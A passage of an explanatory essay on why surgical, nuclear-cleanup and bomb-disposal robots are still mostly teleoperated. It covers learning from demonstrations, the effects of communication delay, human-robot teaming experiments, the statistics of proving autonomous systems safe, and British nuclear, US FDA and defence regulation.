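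### From dead tissue to live animals

In September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues in Seoul reported training a two-armed robot to remove a rabbit's appendix (*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). The robot had to grasp the appendix, lift it, bring in a second instrument and cut with an electric current. It completed the operation in three of four live rabbits, in 15 to 34 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, safety software stopped an arm in an awkward position before the learned software had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

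The surgeon still put the instruments in place before each run and pressed a key during it to tell the software which stage the operation had reached. The robot could make the movements but couldn't reliably detect when each one was due. The team had trained software to recognise the stage from the video, but in the live rabbits its answer matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In the simulator, replacing the correct stage with a video-based guess cut the share of runs that got as far as closing the jaws on the tissue, without endangering the entry port, from 81% to 25%.

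Yee and colleagues also found that a network can copy surgeons more accurately yet operate less safely. As they let more of the network adapt to the recordings, it predicted the surgeons' movements slightly better, but the share of simulator runs in which it strained the entry port or ran into something rose from 6% to 69%. This is probably because the prediction test always starts from where the surgeon's hand was, while a running robot has to continue from wherever its last movement left it.

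Training the software first on recordings from rabbit cadavers helped little. It did not change which versions passed the group's checks for use in live animals, and it noticeably reduced the prediction error only when live recordings were scarce. The group concludes that software for live tissue needs recordings from live tissue. If the same is true of gallbladders, the 17 hours of recordings used to train SRT-H may be of limited use inside a living patient.

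Other groups have automated smaller jobs in living animals. Yee and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which software trained in simulation held tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips. Together, these results suggest that software can handle soft tissue, which was reasonable to doubt in 2016, when STAR needed markers and frequent help. The remaining technical obstacle in surgery is narrower but still serious. The robots have performed short procedures on a few healthy animals or organs, with a person to set up the scene and, in the rabbits, to keep track of the operation. Diseased organs, scarring and sudden bleeding would be a much harder test of the robots' ability to recover when something goes wrong.

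SRT-H did not require a new kind of arm either. If software like this becomes reliable in patients and surgeons still steer every movement, the other causes must be the reason.

### Nuclear waste

Nuclear robotics was further behind. *Towards advanced robotic manipulation for nuclear decommissioning* (Marturi, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2016) describes an industry with "remarkably little use of robots", in which ageing experts did most remote handling with 1960s-style mechanical arms. The few robots in use had no autonomy. The paper's pilot study examined how quickly novices could learn to control modern robots for basic manipulation, as well as autonomous methods. Teaching novices to teleoperate still counted as an advance, so the industry's reliance on remote control did not come from trying autonomy and finding it inadequate.

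Rustam Stolkin, who co-wrote the study, coordinated RoMaNS, an EU-funded project on robots for nuclear waste. In *The robots are coming to clean up our nuclear sites*, published by the EU's research information service, CORDIS, he said that the British cleanup would cost more than €200 billion and that robots would have to do at least 20% of the work. CORDIS credits RoMaNS with advances in robot vision, motion planning, control and operator interfaces, and with showing for the first time how to apply them to nuclear problems. Those advances cover most of the steps from seeing an object to touching it, but demonstrating each step is still a long way from reliably emptying a drum of unknown waste.

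Engineers have since made progress by choosing objects whose shape they know. A team at Lancaster University wrote software that lets a robot grasp and cut pipes using a single onboard camera. The operator gives the command and the robot makes the movements, according to World Nuclear News' *UK researchers develop semi-automatic robots*. Under this arrangement, called supervised autonomy, the operator still makes the hardest judgement, which is whether to cut the pipe. James Taylor, a control engineer on the project, called direct teleoperation "extremely difficult for the operators". He thought full autonomy unlikely to be "deemed safe in the near future", a comment about approval as much as technique.

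*Teaching Robots to Handle Nuclear Waste* (2025) applies imitation learning to the same field. The researchers recorded the movements and forces of people teleoperating a robot, then trained software to repeat the skill. They tested it on inserting a power plug. The task is a fair test of touch, because a slightly misaligned plug jams and the robot has to adjust by touch to get it in. It is a much weaker test of perception, since plugs and sockets have standard shapes.

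The difficulty of automating handling has therefore weakened less as a reason for remote control in nuclear work than in surgery, and it has weakened most for pipes, plugs and other regular objects. It also explains the least about why people still control the robots that handle regular objects, as the remote-controlled crane at the Fukushima fuel pool suggests. For the melted debris a few floors below the pool, the difficulty of handling may well be enough by itself to require a human operator.

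### How teleoperation supplies the training data

Teleoperation can also produce the data that software needs for imitation learning. While a surgeon works at a da Vinci console, the system can record what the camera sees and how the surgeon moves the instruments in response. These recordings come from the same arms and cameras that the software will later control. People steered the robot in every recording used to train SRT-H, including those of staged mistakes.

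Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-H-Embodiment* that for over a decade the main public dataset of surgical robot demonstrations held only about 3 hours of material. They blame this shortage for the poor results of general-purpose robot models in surgery. In a suturing test, several of these models did worse than a smaller model trained only on a few hours of suturing.

In response, they pooled 780 hours of recordings from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot. GR00T-H, a model they trained on the collection, completed a whole suturing task in 25% of trials, while every other model they tested failed every time. On a 29-step sequence on animal tissue, it averaged 64% success. More data clearly helped, but the result is still far from usable. For comparison, Yee and colleagues adapted GR00T-H to their appendix task, and in simulation it never closed the robot's jaws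 on the tissue.

The supply of surgical data could grow enormously. At the 2025 rate, surgeons worldwide would perform 780 hours of da Vinci operations in a little over two hours, even if each operation lasted only an hour. Most of the data from these operations never reaches researchers. Nelson and colleagues cite patient privacy, ethics boards, safety rules and the difficulty of getting precise recordings out of proprietary machines. A manufacturer with access to its own robots' data would have a considerable advantage over a university.

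Demonstrations don't have to come from teleoperation. The Seoul group attached small sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and collected 849 usable demonstrations, just over two hours in all, from four live rabbits without using a robot. In an early version of the device, the depth reading lagged about a third of a second behind the reading of the instrument's angle. When the group left this uncorrected, successful lifts in the simulator fell from 81% to 19%. *SurgVIL* (2026) learns from existing surgical videos, although Yee and colleagues put the error of such methods at 6 to 12 millimetres, which is a lot when the target is a small duct.

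Robots for bomb disposal and nuclear cleanup are unlikely to have as many examples to learn from as surgical robots. Hospitals remove hundreds of thousands of gallbladders, and one is a reasonable guide to the next, whereas TEPCO has removed fuel debris only twice. Bomb technicians can record as much practice as they like on harmless mock-ups, including staged mistakes like those that taught SRT-H to recover from errors, but the recordings would cover only the traps that they or their colleagues had thought of.

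## How delay and human skill favour an operator

Software that can handle objects must still do better than the person it would replace, which is hard when a trained operator has a good connection to the robot. The operator constantly corrects the robot's movements, which works only if the information coming back is current, so a delay makes the operator much less effective.

### What a delay does

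Force feedback is especially sensitive to delay. Suppose an operator swings the master arm from side to side once a second while the robot arm pushes against something springy. The force on the operator's hand should always pull it back towards the middle. If the force arrives half a second late, which is half a cycle, the hand has already crossed to the other side and the force pushes it further out. A quarter-second delay is no better, because the force is then strongest as the hand passes the middle and pushes it the way it is already going, which makes the movement grow.

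Slowing down helps, because the lag depends on the operator's speed as well as on the delay. At one swing every ten seconds, a half-second delay puts the force only 18° behind. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, warns that delays on computer networks can easily destabilise force feedback and that designers need countermeasures. They can add damping, which makes the arm feel sluggish, or leave out the force signal and let the operator rely on the picture.

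A delayed picture can also make the operator overshoot. The operator sees the gripper to the left of a peg, moves it right, sees no change, moves it right again and goes past the peg. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators worked out a remedy on their own, called "move-and-wait". They make a short movement, stop until the picture catches up, then make the next one.

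*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970), a study done at MIT, measured how much a delay slows an operator. Black recorded the camera picture on one tape machine and played it back on a second, 26 inches further along the same tape, so that the operator saw everything 3.5 seconds late. Three people used one of Argonne's electric arms, with its force feedback switched off, to stack blocks, move a peg from one hole to another and fit a plate over a peg. Nobody told them how to cope with the delay, but all of them would make a move, then wait to see its result before making the next. The tasks took about ten times as long as they did without the delay.

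Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had already found that, at least under some conditions, they could predict how long a task would take with a delay from how people performed without one. A simplified version of the calculation treats the task as n separate moves. Each move takes m seconds to make, then the operator waits d seconds for the picture and takes r seconds to react, so the task time T is

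T = n(m + d + r).

A task of 12 moves, with 0.2 seconds for each movement and 0.2 for each reaction, takes 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 seconds without delay. With a delay of 3.5 seconds on each move, it takes 12 × 3.9 = 46.8 seconds, nearly ten times as long. These numbers are only an illustration, but in Black's measurements the time also rose in a straight line with the number of waits, and each wait added slightly more time than the delay itself. The formula works less well for very short delays, because people then steer continuously instead of waiting.

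Delay hinders an operator most during precise contact, which takes many small moves and is also where software is weakest. Black's operators could carry a block across the table in a few large movements but needed many small ones to line it up, and this alignment took a larger share of the time when there was a delay. Their hands also drifted while they waited, and just breathing could spoil a fine alignment. With the force feedback off, an operator could press the jaws hard against the table without knowing it, then go through several rounds of moving and waiting before finding out why the arm was stuck.

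### When it pays to hand over the moves

Software can reduce the time lost to delay by making the operator wait less often. If the robot can carry out four moves after each command, the operator can complete the 12 moves with three commands. With a 3.5-second delay, the total wait falls from 42 seconds to 10.5. With a 12-millisecond delay, the same software saves about a tenth of a second.

Much of the early interest in supervised autonomy came from space research, because the delay there can be several seconds or far more. In *Space teleoperation through time delay*, Sheridan (1993) reviewed thirty years of this research and described two main remedies. One is a predictive display, which shows the operator where the arm should end up before the real picture arrives. The other is to have the robot do more by itself.

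Bomb technicians, nuclear operators and surgeons have had much less reason to use either remedy, because they usually work close to the robot. Even in the Sellafield trial, where the operators were eight miles from the robot dog, a signal needed far less than a thousandth of a second to travel there and back. Cameras and software add more delay, but rarely enough to make operators pause after each move to see its result. A good link doesn't prevent autonomy, but it removes one of the strongest reasons to pay for it.

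In the 2015 finals of its Robotics Challenge, DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, deliberately degraded the link between operators and robots to push teams towards autonomy. The robots had to do jobs inspired by the Fukushima accident, such as opening a door and turning a valve. While they worked indoors, DARPA cut off most of the data for up to 30 seconds at a time. Waiting 30 seconds after each of twelve moves would have used up six minutes of a team's hour.

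The teams gave their robots more of the work, but far from all of it. Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020), in *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*, describe systems in which programmers wrote the motions in advance and operators supervised the robot as it performed them. They also cite an analysis of the finals that linked better performance to a better balance of tasks between operator and robot. Although operators helped, teams attributed some of the robots' falls to operator error in their published accounts.

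When DARPA made the communication link worse in its contest, software took over some of the operators' work. This is close to a direct test of whether the link makes a difference. But the teams knew the tasks beforehand, which made it much easier to prepare the software. They also used different numbers of operators in different roles, so comparing teams can't isolate the effect of autonomy.

### Surgery over long distances

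Surgeons and manufacturers have put a lot of effort into improving the link between operator and robot so that a skilled person can steer from farther away. In 2001, surgeons in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, with a delay of 155 milliseconds.

Distance on Earth need not add much more than that. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and no two places are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a direct cable could carry a command and bring back the result within a fifth of a second. Real cables take longer routes, and video processing adds more delay. Black put a signal's round trip to the Moon, through a relay satellite, at five to six seconds.

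Skill can make up for a short delay. *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (2022) describes an experiment in which 34 people did four tasks with a surgical robot at delays of up to 300 milliseconds. They were already measurably slower at 70 milliseconds, but those with experience of robotic surgery did at least as well with a delay of 100 milliseconds as the less experienced did with none. A hospital with no specialist might therefore do better to have one operate remotely with a slight delay than to rely on a beginner in the room.

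Real networks can come close to that figure. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* (2024), a study of stomach removal in live pigs, reports delays of 107 to 132 milliseconds on four wired networks. The surgeons completed their standard test tasks on all the international connections, but researchers still disagree about how much delay is acceptable.

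Surgeons have also used such links on patients. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (2026) covers five operations with a delay of about 12 milliseconds, which would add only 0.14 seconds to the 12-move task above. Control was interrupted once, when a local cable became disconnected during the first operation and the surgeon at the bedside took over.

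Five patients are too few to show how often a link would fail. In *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) ask whether clinicians have been too optimistic about the delays they can tolerate. Remote surgery also needs a surgeon at the bedside, which limits how much skilled labour it saves. A bomb disposal robot has nobody beside it to take over, so if its link fails, it can only wait or act on its own.

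Other researchers are trying to shorten the operator's reaction time, r in the formula. *Haptic Feedback Reduces Telesurgery Operators’ Reaction Times Compared to Conventional Stimulation* (2026) reports the first test in humans of a system that gives telesurgery operators signals they can feel.

Human skill also lets engineers try a new kind of robot before it can do the job by itself. In July 2026 *Nature* published an account of two gallbladder removals in pigs by humanoid robots at the University of California San Diego. Surgeons guided the robots, according to ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026). A humanoid led one operation with a surgeon assisting, and two humanoids worked together in the other. The team hopes to use humanoids on ships or in villages because they take up less space than many surgical robots and can stand where a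 human assistant would.

SRT-H, which worked by itself, had needed about 17 hours of recordings to learn only the middle part of this operation, while the surgeons who guided the humanoids already knew all of it. The operations on two pigs showed that the humanoids could do the job, but two are far too few to judge the new robots' safety. Michael Yip, one of the researchers, had co-written the 2017 review of autonomy in surgical robots, so the team almost certainly knew about the alternatives when it chose human control.

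### Steering by hand compared with getting help

Even a skilled person shouldn't necessarily steer every movement. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues tested several alternatives with twelve expert operators. Six had worked in bomb disposal robotics, three of them as professional technicians, and six had operated MIT's robot in the DARPA contest. The operators used a two-armed robot, out of their sight, to put a cylinder into a container, pull a cylinder out of a box while holding the box still, and open a cabinet to press a button inside.

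In the most direct method, operators moved a small replica of the robot's arms while watching pictures from four cameras. Adding a three-dimensional view slowed them down, probably because they had to adjust the view while moving the arms. In the slowest method, they dragged an image of the robot's hands to the right place on a screen and approved the movement that the computer planned. This method slowed the bomb disposal group more than it slowed the group from the contest.

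The operators did much better with the same screen when the software also suggested each movement. They could accept a suggestion or reject it and place the hands themselves. With the suggestions, they were about as fast as with the replica arms, bumped into the target object less often and reported a lower workload. The gap between the two groups of experts also disappeared.

Bomb technicians might gain more than this in the field, where they mostly use switches and joysticks that move one joint at a time. The replica arms were better than those controls, and the assistance still matched them for speed. But the software had learned all three tasks in advance, which would not be possible with a home-made bomb. Results were also poor without the software's suggestions, so designers who replace hand control with a computer screen risk making experts worse unless the software does some of the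 planning.

Mixing manual and autonomous driving can be faster than steering by hand alone. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019), twelve volunteers, mostly students, used a wheeled robot to search a corridor and offices at the University of Birmingham for stuffed animals representing live and dead victims. The researchers put an unexpected box in the robot's way, shiny surfaces confused its laser sensor, and one office had weak WiFi.

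Everyone did the search in three ways. In one, they steered throughout. In another, they could switch between steering and autonomous driving whenever they liked. In the third, they could still switch, but the software could also do so when it rated progress as poor.

| Who decides when the robot drives itself | Average time | Workload score (lower is easier) | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|---|
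| Nobody; the operator always steers | 366 seconds | 39 | none |
| The operator | 328 seconds | 26 | 9 |
| The operator or the software | 350 seconds | 30 | 15 |

The operators were about 10% faster when they could choose whether to steer than when they always had to. When the software could also decide who steered, the average lay in between, but it was not statistically different from either. Chiou and colleagues blame a struggle for control. For example, an operator might drive closer to a hazard sign to read it, and the software would take over because it treated this as a failure to reach the middle of the room. The operator would then take control back.

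The software's interventions had seemed much more useful in an earlier experiment in simulation. The average time was 374 seconds when both the operator and the software could switch, compared with 419 when only the operator could. But the operators had driven the same course seven months before, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The simulated task also gave them fewer reasons to leave the planned route, and so fewer causes of conflict with the software. Assistance seems to work better when the software can take account of what the operator is trying to do, or when the operator decides whether to use it.

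Robots did well even without human direction in a search that didn't require them to handle objects. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) covers 16 missions by teams of wheeled, tracked, flying or four-legged robots. The first four were recorded cave searches, in which operators steered by hand only 3.6% of the time. The other twelve were half-hour searches of a test site in Brisbane for 16 hidden objects, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin. Two very experienced operators each directed the robots in three of these missions and had to let them search alone in three others.

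The operators were free to steer the robots by hand, but did so for only about 1% of the mission time. For 70% of it they used "directed autonomy", in which a person can give the robots a task or mark an area to search first, and the robots do the driving.

With an operator directing them, the robots found 90 of the 96 objects, compared with 81 when they searched alone. Seven of the nine extra finds came from one pair of missions, in which an obstacle had left only a narrow way into part of the course. In that pair, the robots found 14 objects with an operator and 7 alone. Over the other five pairs, they found 76 with an operator and 74 alone. In the last pair, they found all 16 objects either way, but finished four minutes sooner alone.

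The operator helped most in unusual situations, which are hard to predict before a mission. Even when the robots searched alone, a person had to confirm each find because the object detectors raised many false alarms. Safety staff also followed the robots and could stop them.

Operators can also make things worse. One operator in the study recalled an earlier cave run in which they lost confidence in the robots, took over, rolled them and damaged the hardware. Robinson and colleagues cite research in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures.

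### What skill leaves unexplained

These experiments are small, and only the one with expert operators involved handling objects. They date from 2022 or earlier, and robot software has improved since. Research on SRT-H and other surgical robots has extended the comparison to soft tissue, where software is still slower than a surgeon. The recent studies of long-distance surgery tested whether surgeons could work over the link, but not whether assistance would help them.

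Still, the results favour mixtures of human and robot control over steering everything by hand. Human skill helps explain why a person is still there, particularly to handle contact and surprises, but it explains much less well why that person so often gets no help with driving or moving the arm into place. A 10% saving in time may not justify new equipment, but fewer collisions should also matter to a technician working next to a bomb, and a lower workload should matter to anyone who operates a robot for hours. At least one major customer, the British Ministry of Defence, had access to the evidence, because it helped to fund Chiou and colleagues' experiments.

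Skill alone does not explain why operators steer by hand, because inexperienced operators, who should need the most help, have done so too. At Fukushima in 2011, plant workers had to operate robots after only brief training, often for hours at a time in protective suits while radiation alarms went off. According to Chiou and colleagues, the robots had various autonomous capabilities, but the operators steered them entirely by hand.

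## Why it is hard to prove an autonomous robot safe

One reason to leave a robot's autonomous functions switched off is that nobody has shown them to be safe, though they may be. A machine can also be dangerous despite having all the right safety paperwork. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe. The official review, led by Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now includes an appendix on the shortcomings of that safety case in its guide for inspectors.

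Autonomous robots tend to have the opposite problem. Some may already be safe enough for certain jobs, but their makers can't produce the evidence.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot fails with probability p each time it does a job, and one job doesn't affect the next. It will complete n jobs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long run of successes would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at luck of 1 in 20, so the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open, called the 95% upper bound, solves

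(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 jobs, its maker needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, an estimate known as the rule of three. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

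The approximation is too rough for records with few trials, so the table uses the exact equation. TEPCO's staff and da Vinci surgeons steer their robots, so the rows for those robots show only what the same number of failure-free trials would prove about an autonomous robot.

| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | What has that many cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | TEPCO's retrievals of fuel debris so far |
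| 8 | 31% | The gallbladders in the test of SRT-H |
| 615 | 0.5% | All the fuel assemblies in the pool at Fukushima's reactor 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | A large surgical trial |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Three and a half days of da Vinci operations worldwide |

A robot that failed in 31% of its operations would still complete eight in a row about one time in twenty. SRT-H's true failure rate on such organs may be far lower, but eight trials are too few to show that.

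The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the real work and that the robot stays the same. The second condition is hard to meet with software that learns from examples. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, notes that even the order of the training examples can noticeably change the result. Any change to the training will therefore probably require validating the software again from the start. A company that corrects a fault after 20,000 clean trials may have to start counting again.

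### Where the trials would come from

Surgery has many similar cases on which to test a robot. Suppose surgeons seriously injured the bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. A large but feasible trial of about 1,000 operations could show that a robot did no worse, if none of them caused such an injury.

The millions of operations that surgeons have performed with robots don't show that an autonomous robot is safe, because surgeons controlled those robots. An autonomous robot would have to build its own record on patients, presumably with a surgeon ready to stop it. But when the surgeon stops it, nobody finds out whether it would have made a harmful cut or corrected itself. Counting every intervention as a failure would therefore overstate the robot's failure rate, and counting none would understate it. Researchers have hardly begun to collect this evidence for the newest kind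 of software. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review of AI in chest surgery for cancer, notes a lack of clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI.

Some nuclear cleanup jobs are repetitive, but they aren't repeated often enough to prove a robot safe. If a robot emptied the whole fuel pool at reactor 2 without a fault, TEPCO could conclude only that it fails less than about once in 200 lifts, and there would be no fuel left in the pool to lift. Safety is even harder to prove for retrieving melted debris, because the second retrieval isn't really a repeat of the first.

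Bomb technicians could test an autonomous robot on thousands of mock-ups, but the results would apply to real bombs only if those bombs were like the mock-ups, and bomb-makers can deliberately build them differently. So no number of trials without a failure is enough by itself to prove the robot safe for bomb disposal.

### Why engineers can't rely on inspection instead

Engineers seldom depend on trials alone. They know the strength of steel and the weight of a lift car, so they can calculate whether the cable will hold without 30,000 test rides. Ordinary software allows similar reasoning. Its developers write down what the program should do, trace each requirement to a part of the code, and concentrate their tests on the input values where the program's behaviour changes. They can then predict what it will do between those values.

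Adelard explains why this reasoning doesn't work for machine learning. Developers mostly use machine learning for tasks they can't specify completely, such as recognising a person in a picture. If they could write down the right answer for every picture, they could probably write an ordinary program. They can't, so the training examples have to serve as the specification. Nobody can then trace a requirement to a particular part of the trained network, and testers have found faults far from where they would expect the difficult cases.

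That leaves testing the software only by its inputs and outputs, but a camera can produce far more pictures than anyone could test. Some networks also output a confidence score with each answer, but Adelard advises against relying on the score during operation because there is little evidence that it matches the chance of the answer being right. The report concludes that an AI component can't currently achieve the reliability that engineers expect of conventional software.

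This is a much bigger problem for SRT-H than for a bone-milling robot, because engineers can use traditional methods to examine software that only carries out a surgeon's plan.

### What British nuclear law asks for

British law requires the operator of a nuclear site to show that the risks of an activity are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The risk must be tolerable, and the operator must have taken every further precaution that is reasonable. The law has no list of permitted robots. Pritchard, Asgari and Farrell (2019), in *Review of Regulatory Issues of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, found that because these rules set goals and don't prescribe methods, they did not appear to be hindering the use of autonomous robots.

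ALARP involves comparing the options, and the comparison can count for or against autonomy. According to Adelard, a site could justify an AI component of uncertain reliability if it removes more risk than it adds. At a nuclear site, the greatest risk a robot removes is usually workers' exposure to radiation, but remote control removes that too. An autonomous robot therefore needs some other advantage over a teleoperated one, such as fewer collisions or a faster cleanup, and its operator has to show that this advantage outweighs the added uncertainty.

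Sellafield has already made some glovebox work safer without autonomy. AtkinsRéalis, an engineering company, put a remotely controlled arm into two gloveboxes there so that workers no longer had to reach in with their hands. It also led the work on the safety case. A Sellafield manager told World Nuclear News, in *Robotic arm retrofitted to old glovebox at Sellafield*, that the project had finished months early and well under budget. The next robot will have to be safer than this arm, which is harder than being safer than a worker's gloved hands.

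### Assuming that the AI will fail

ONR has also explored how a site might justify using AI. In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator and companies work through the safety argument for a proposed system before anyone applies to use it. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes the first sandbox, in 2023, which covered a robotic glovebox and software for finding defects in a plant's structure.

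The robotic glovebox would process highly radioactive material, a job that technicians do by hand. The participants considered two versions. In one, a person steers the arms while AI pushes back through the controls to prevent collisions. In the other, the AI does the work and a person supervises from a distance. In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) describe an example safety case they gave the sandbox for an initial design of an AI glovebox. They built the safety case with SACE, a step-by-step method for writing safety cases for autonomous systems.

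The participants did not think anyone could give a failure rate for the AI. If a failure could do serious harm, they recommended assuming that the AI will fail (a failure probability of 1) and then working out what else would prevent the harm. For the glovebox, their main answer was to replace the ordinary enclosure with one strong enough to withstand the arm's hardest blow, so that no mistake by the AI could break it open. They also discussed using a weaker arm and having conventional software check each movement.

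In *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023), Anderson and Dennis apply the same idea to an imaginary robot that surveys a pond of spent fuel. They examine the risk that it collides with the pond or its contents. Their first solution surrounds the robot with whiskers connected to switches. If a whisker touches something, its switch cuts the power to the propellers. Engineers can calculate how often such a simple device will fail, whatever software steers the robot. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that a site could use this argument now.

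The whiskers can only stop the robot, whereas a more capable system could steer around the obstacle. Anderson and Dennis's second solution therefore makes safety depend on the steering software. An image classifier and a separate sensor both check for obstacles, and the robot responds if either detects one. A program made of explicit rules then chooses how to avoid the collision, and engineers check those rules by mathematical proof. The methods exist, but the software tools weren't mature enough for a nuclear site.

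Anderson and Dennis conclude that autonomy alone is not necessarily a barrier. But in their safety case, they assume that the site has already compared its options and found that it needs an autonomous robot. That may be the hardest part of the argument to make, given the success of the remotely controlled arm at Sellafield.

A simple guard works well when engineers can describe the harm simply, such as touching a wall or breaking a box, and when stopping is safe. It can also work in bone surgery, where the MAKO system keeps the cutting tool inside a zone drawn from a scan. A guard is much less useful in soft tissue, where the duct a robot should cut may be a few millimetres from one it must leave alone. The guard would need to distinguish the two, and it is hard to prove that an AI can do that. A guard is also less useful with a bomb, because the first touch may set it off. The tasks where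 a guard is easiest to build are largely those where machines already do some of the work.

Researchers at the University of York have since tried to specify what an autonomous glovebox arm would have to do safely. In *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*, Imrie and Stefanakos (2025) describe a mock glovebox with 3D-printed fuel pellets and an arm that learns by trial and error, mostly in a simulator. Among other requirements, the arm must put each object in the right place and leave the glovebox intact. The team also needs evidence that the simulated objects behave like real ones. The analysis assumes that somebody has untangled the objects before the arm starts, which may not be possible with real waste.

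### From gloveboxes to pictures

A second sandbox ran for seven months and ended in March 2026. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes two uses of AI, both for interpreting pictures. One finds defects in X-ray images of welds. The other helps sort radioactive waste and judge how runny a sludge is from video of falling drops.

For welds, the target is to detect at least 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence. If the software misses none, the equation from earlier becomes 0.9^n = 0.05, so it has to find all 29 defects in a test of 29. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would need about a thousand times as many trials. The project's engineers can accept the 90% target because other safety measures protect against a missed defect. Even so, real examples are scarce because good welders make few defects.

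The waste-sorting software recognises about 80% of the items it should, whereas workers who sort by hand and check with a radiation detector have sent no waste to the wrong place. The developers want to match that record with a separate detector, which contains no AI and checks each item the software picks out.

ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing rules. This is encouraging, but the finding rests on limited information, and ONR says it isn't a formal regulatory position. It is also narrow, since neither project examined whether an AI-controlled arm could cut a pipe. According to the same report, there are still few AI systems in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly ones that support safety-related functions.

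### How American regulators clear surgical robots

In the United States, most surgical robots reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its robot is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, an industry guide, puts the review at about 90 days. According to RegDataLab's *510(k) K253556*, the FDA received an application for a version of the da Vinci on 14 November 2025 and cleared it 63 days later. The same source counts 198 other clearances for Intuitive, the da Vinci's manufacturer.

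A new device with no suitable predicate can go through the De Novo procedure, which requires full evidence of safety and effectiveness and a review of about 150 days. The FDA reserves a third, stricter procedure, premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices. Lee and colleagues found that most surgical robots had gone through 510(k), although a growing number had gone through De Novo.

The FDA's method of comparing a new device with an existing one, called its predicate, works poorly for a robot that makes its own decisions. When a company builds a robot like the da Vinci, the surgeon still makes the decisions, so the FDA mainly needs to know whether the instruments do what the surgeon commands. If software chooses where to cut, the FDA also needs to know whether the software chooses well, which the da Vinci's record can't show. The first company to sell such a robot would probably have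 to run an expensive clinical study, while later companies might be able to use that robot as their predicate.

Even a robot with no such autonomy can face extra regulatory requirements if it is new enough. The FDA authorised MIRA, a miniature surgical robot, through its De Novo pathway and required a study of its use after it went on sale. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* lists what the study must record, including how often surgeons had to switch to open surgery and how often the device contributed to harm.

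In 2025 and 2026, the FDA mostly cleared more robots that surgeons control. In December 2025 it cleared two competitors to the da Vinci, Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus, as Alexander (2025) reports in *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*. Revolve Surgical, a Canadian company, has won clearance for an arm that works under the surgeon's direct control. It aims to eventually bring "physical AI" into operating rooms, according to MassRobotics' *Revolve Surgical wins FDA clearance for surgical robot*. Starting with a hand-controlled arm gets a product through the easier regulatory process and into hospitals, where the company could also collect data for a more autonomous robot.

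AI has been accepted more easily where it only guides the doctor's movements. The FDA cleared AI software for Ion, Intuitive's robot for taking lung samples. MedTech Dive reports that when the suspicious spot has moved since the patient's scan, the software compares live images with the original plan and corrects the view along the route. Lee and colleagues found that by 2023 the FDA recognised machine learning in only two of the 49 surgical robots, although manufacturers advertised it in more.

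The FDA issued draft guidance in September 2026 and held a workshop in December, which suggests that it is still deciding what evidence to ask for. Until it decides, a manufacturer can't be sure how large a study of an autonomous robot would have to be.

### Bomb disposal and the rules on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, the best-known American rule on military autonomy, barely applies to bomb disposal robots. The January 2023 version, which replaced one from 2012, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive covers weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms, so a robot that opens doors, inspects a package or cuts a wire is outside its scope.

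A robot that carries a disruptor is a less obvious case, because the disruptor fires a jet or a projectile, though at a bomb rather than an enemy. Even if military lawyers treated this robot as a weapon, the directive wouldn't forbid it to act autonomously. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

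*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that under British defence policy, a system is acceptably safe when it meets its safety requirements well enough for the responsible officials to sign it off. For a remotely controlled robot, those officials have to be satisfied that the arm, brakes and radio work. If the robot also chooses where to aim the disruptor, they have to be satisfied that it will choose correctly, and no series of trials can fully prove that.

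### Why nobody asks this of a surgeon

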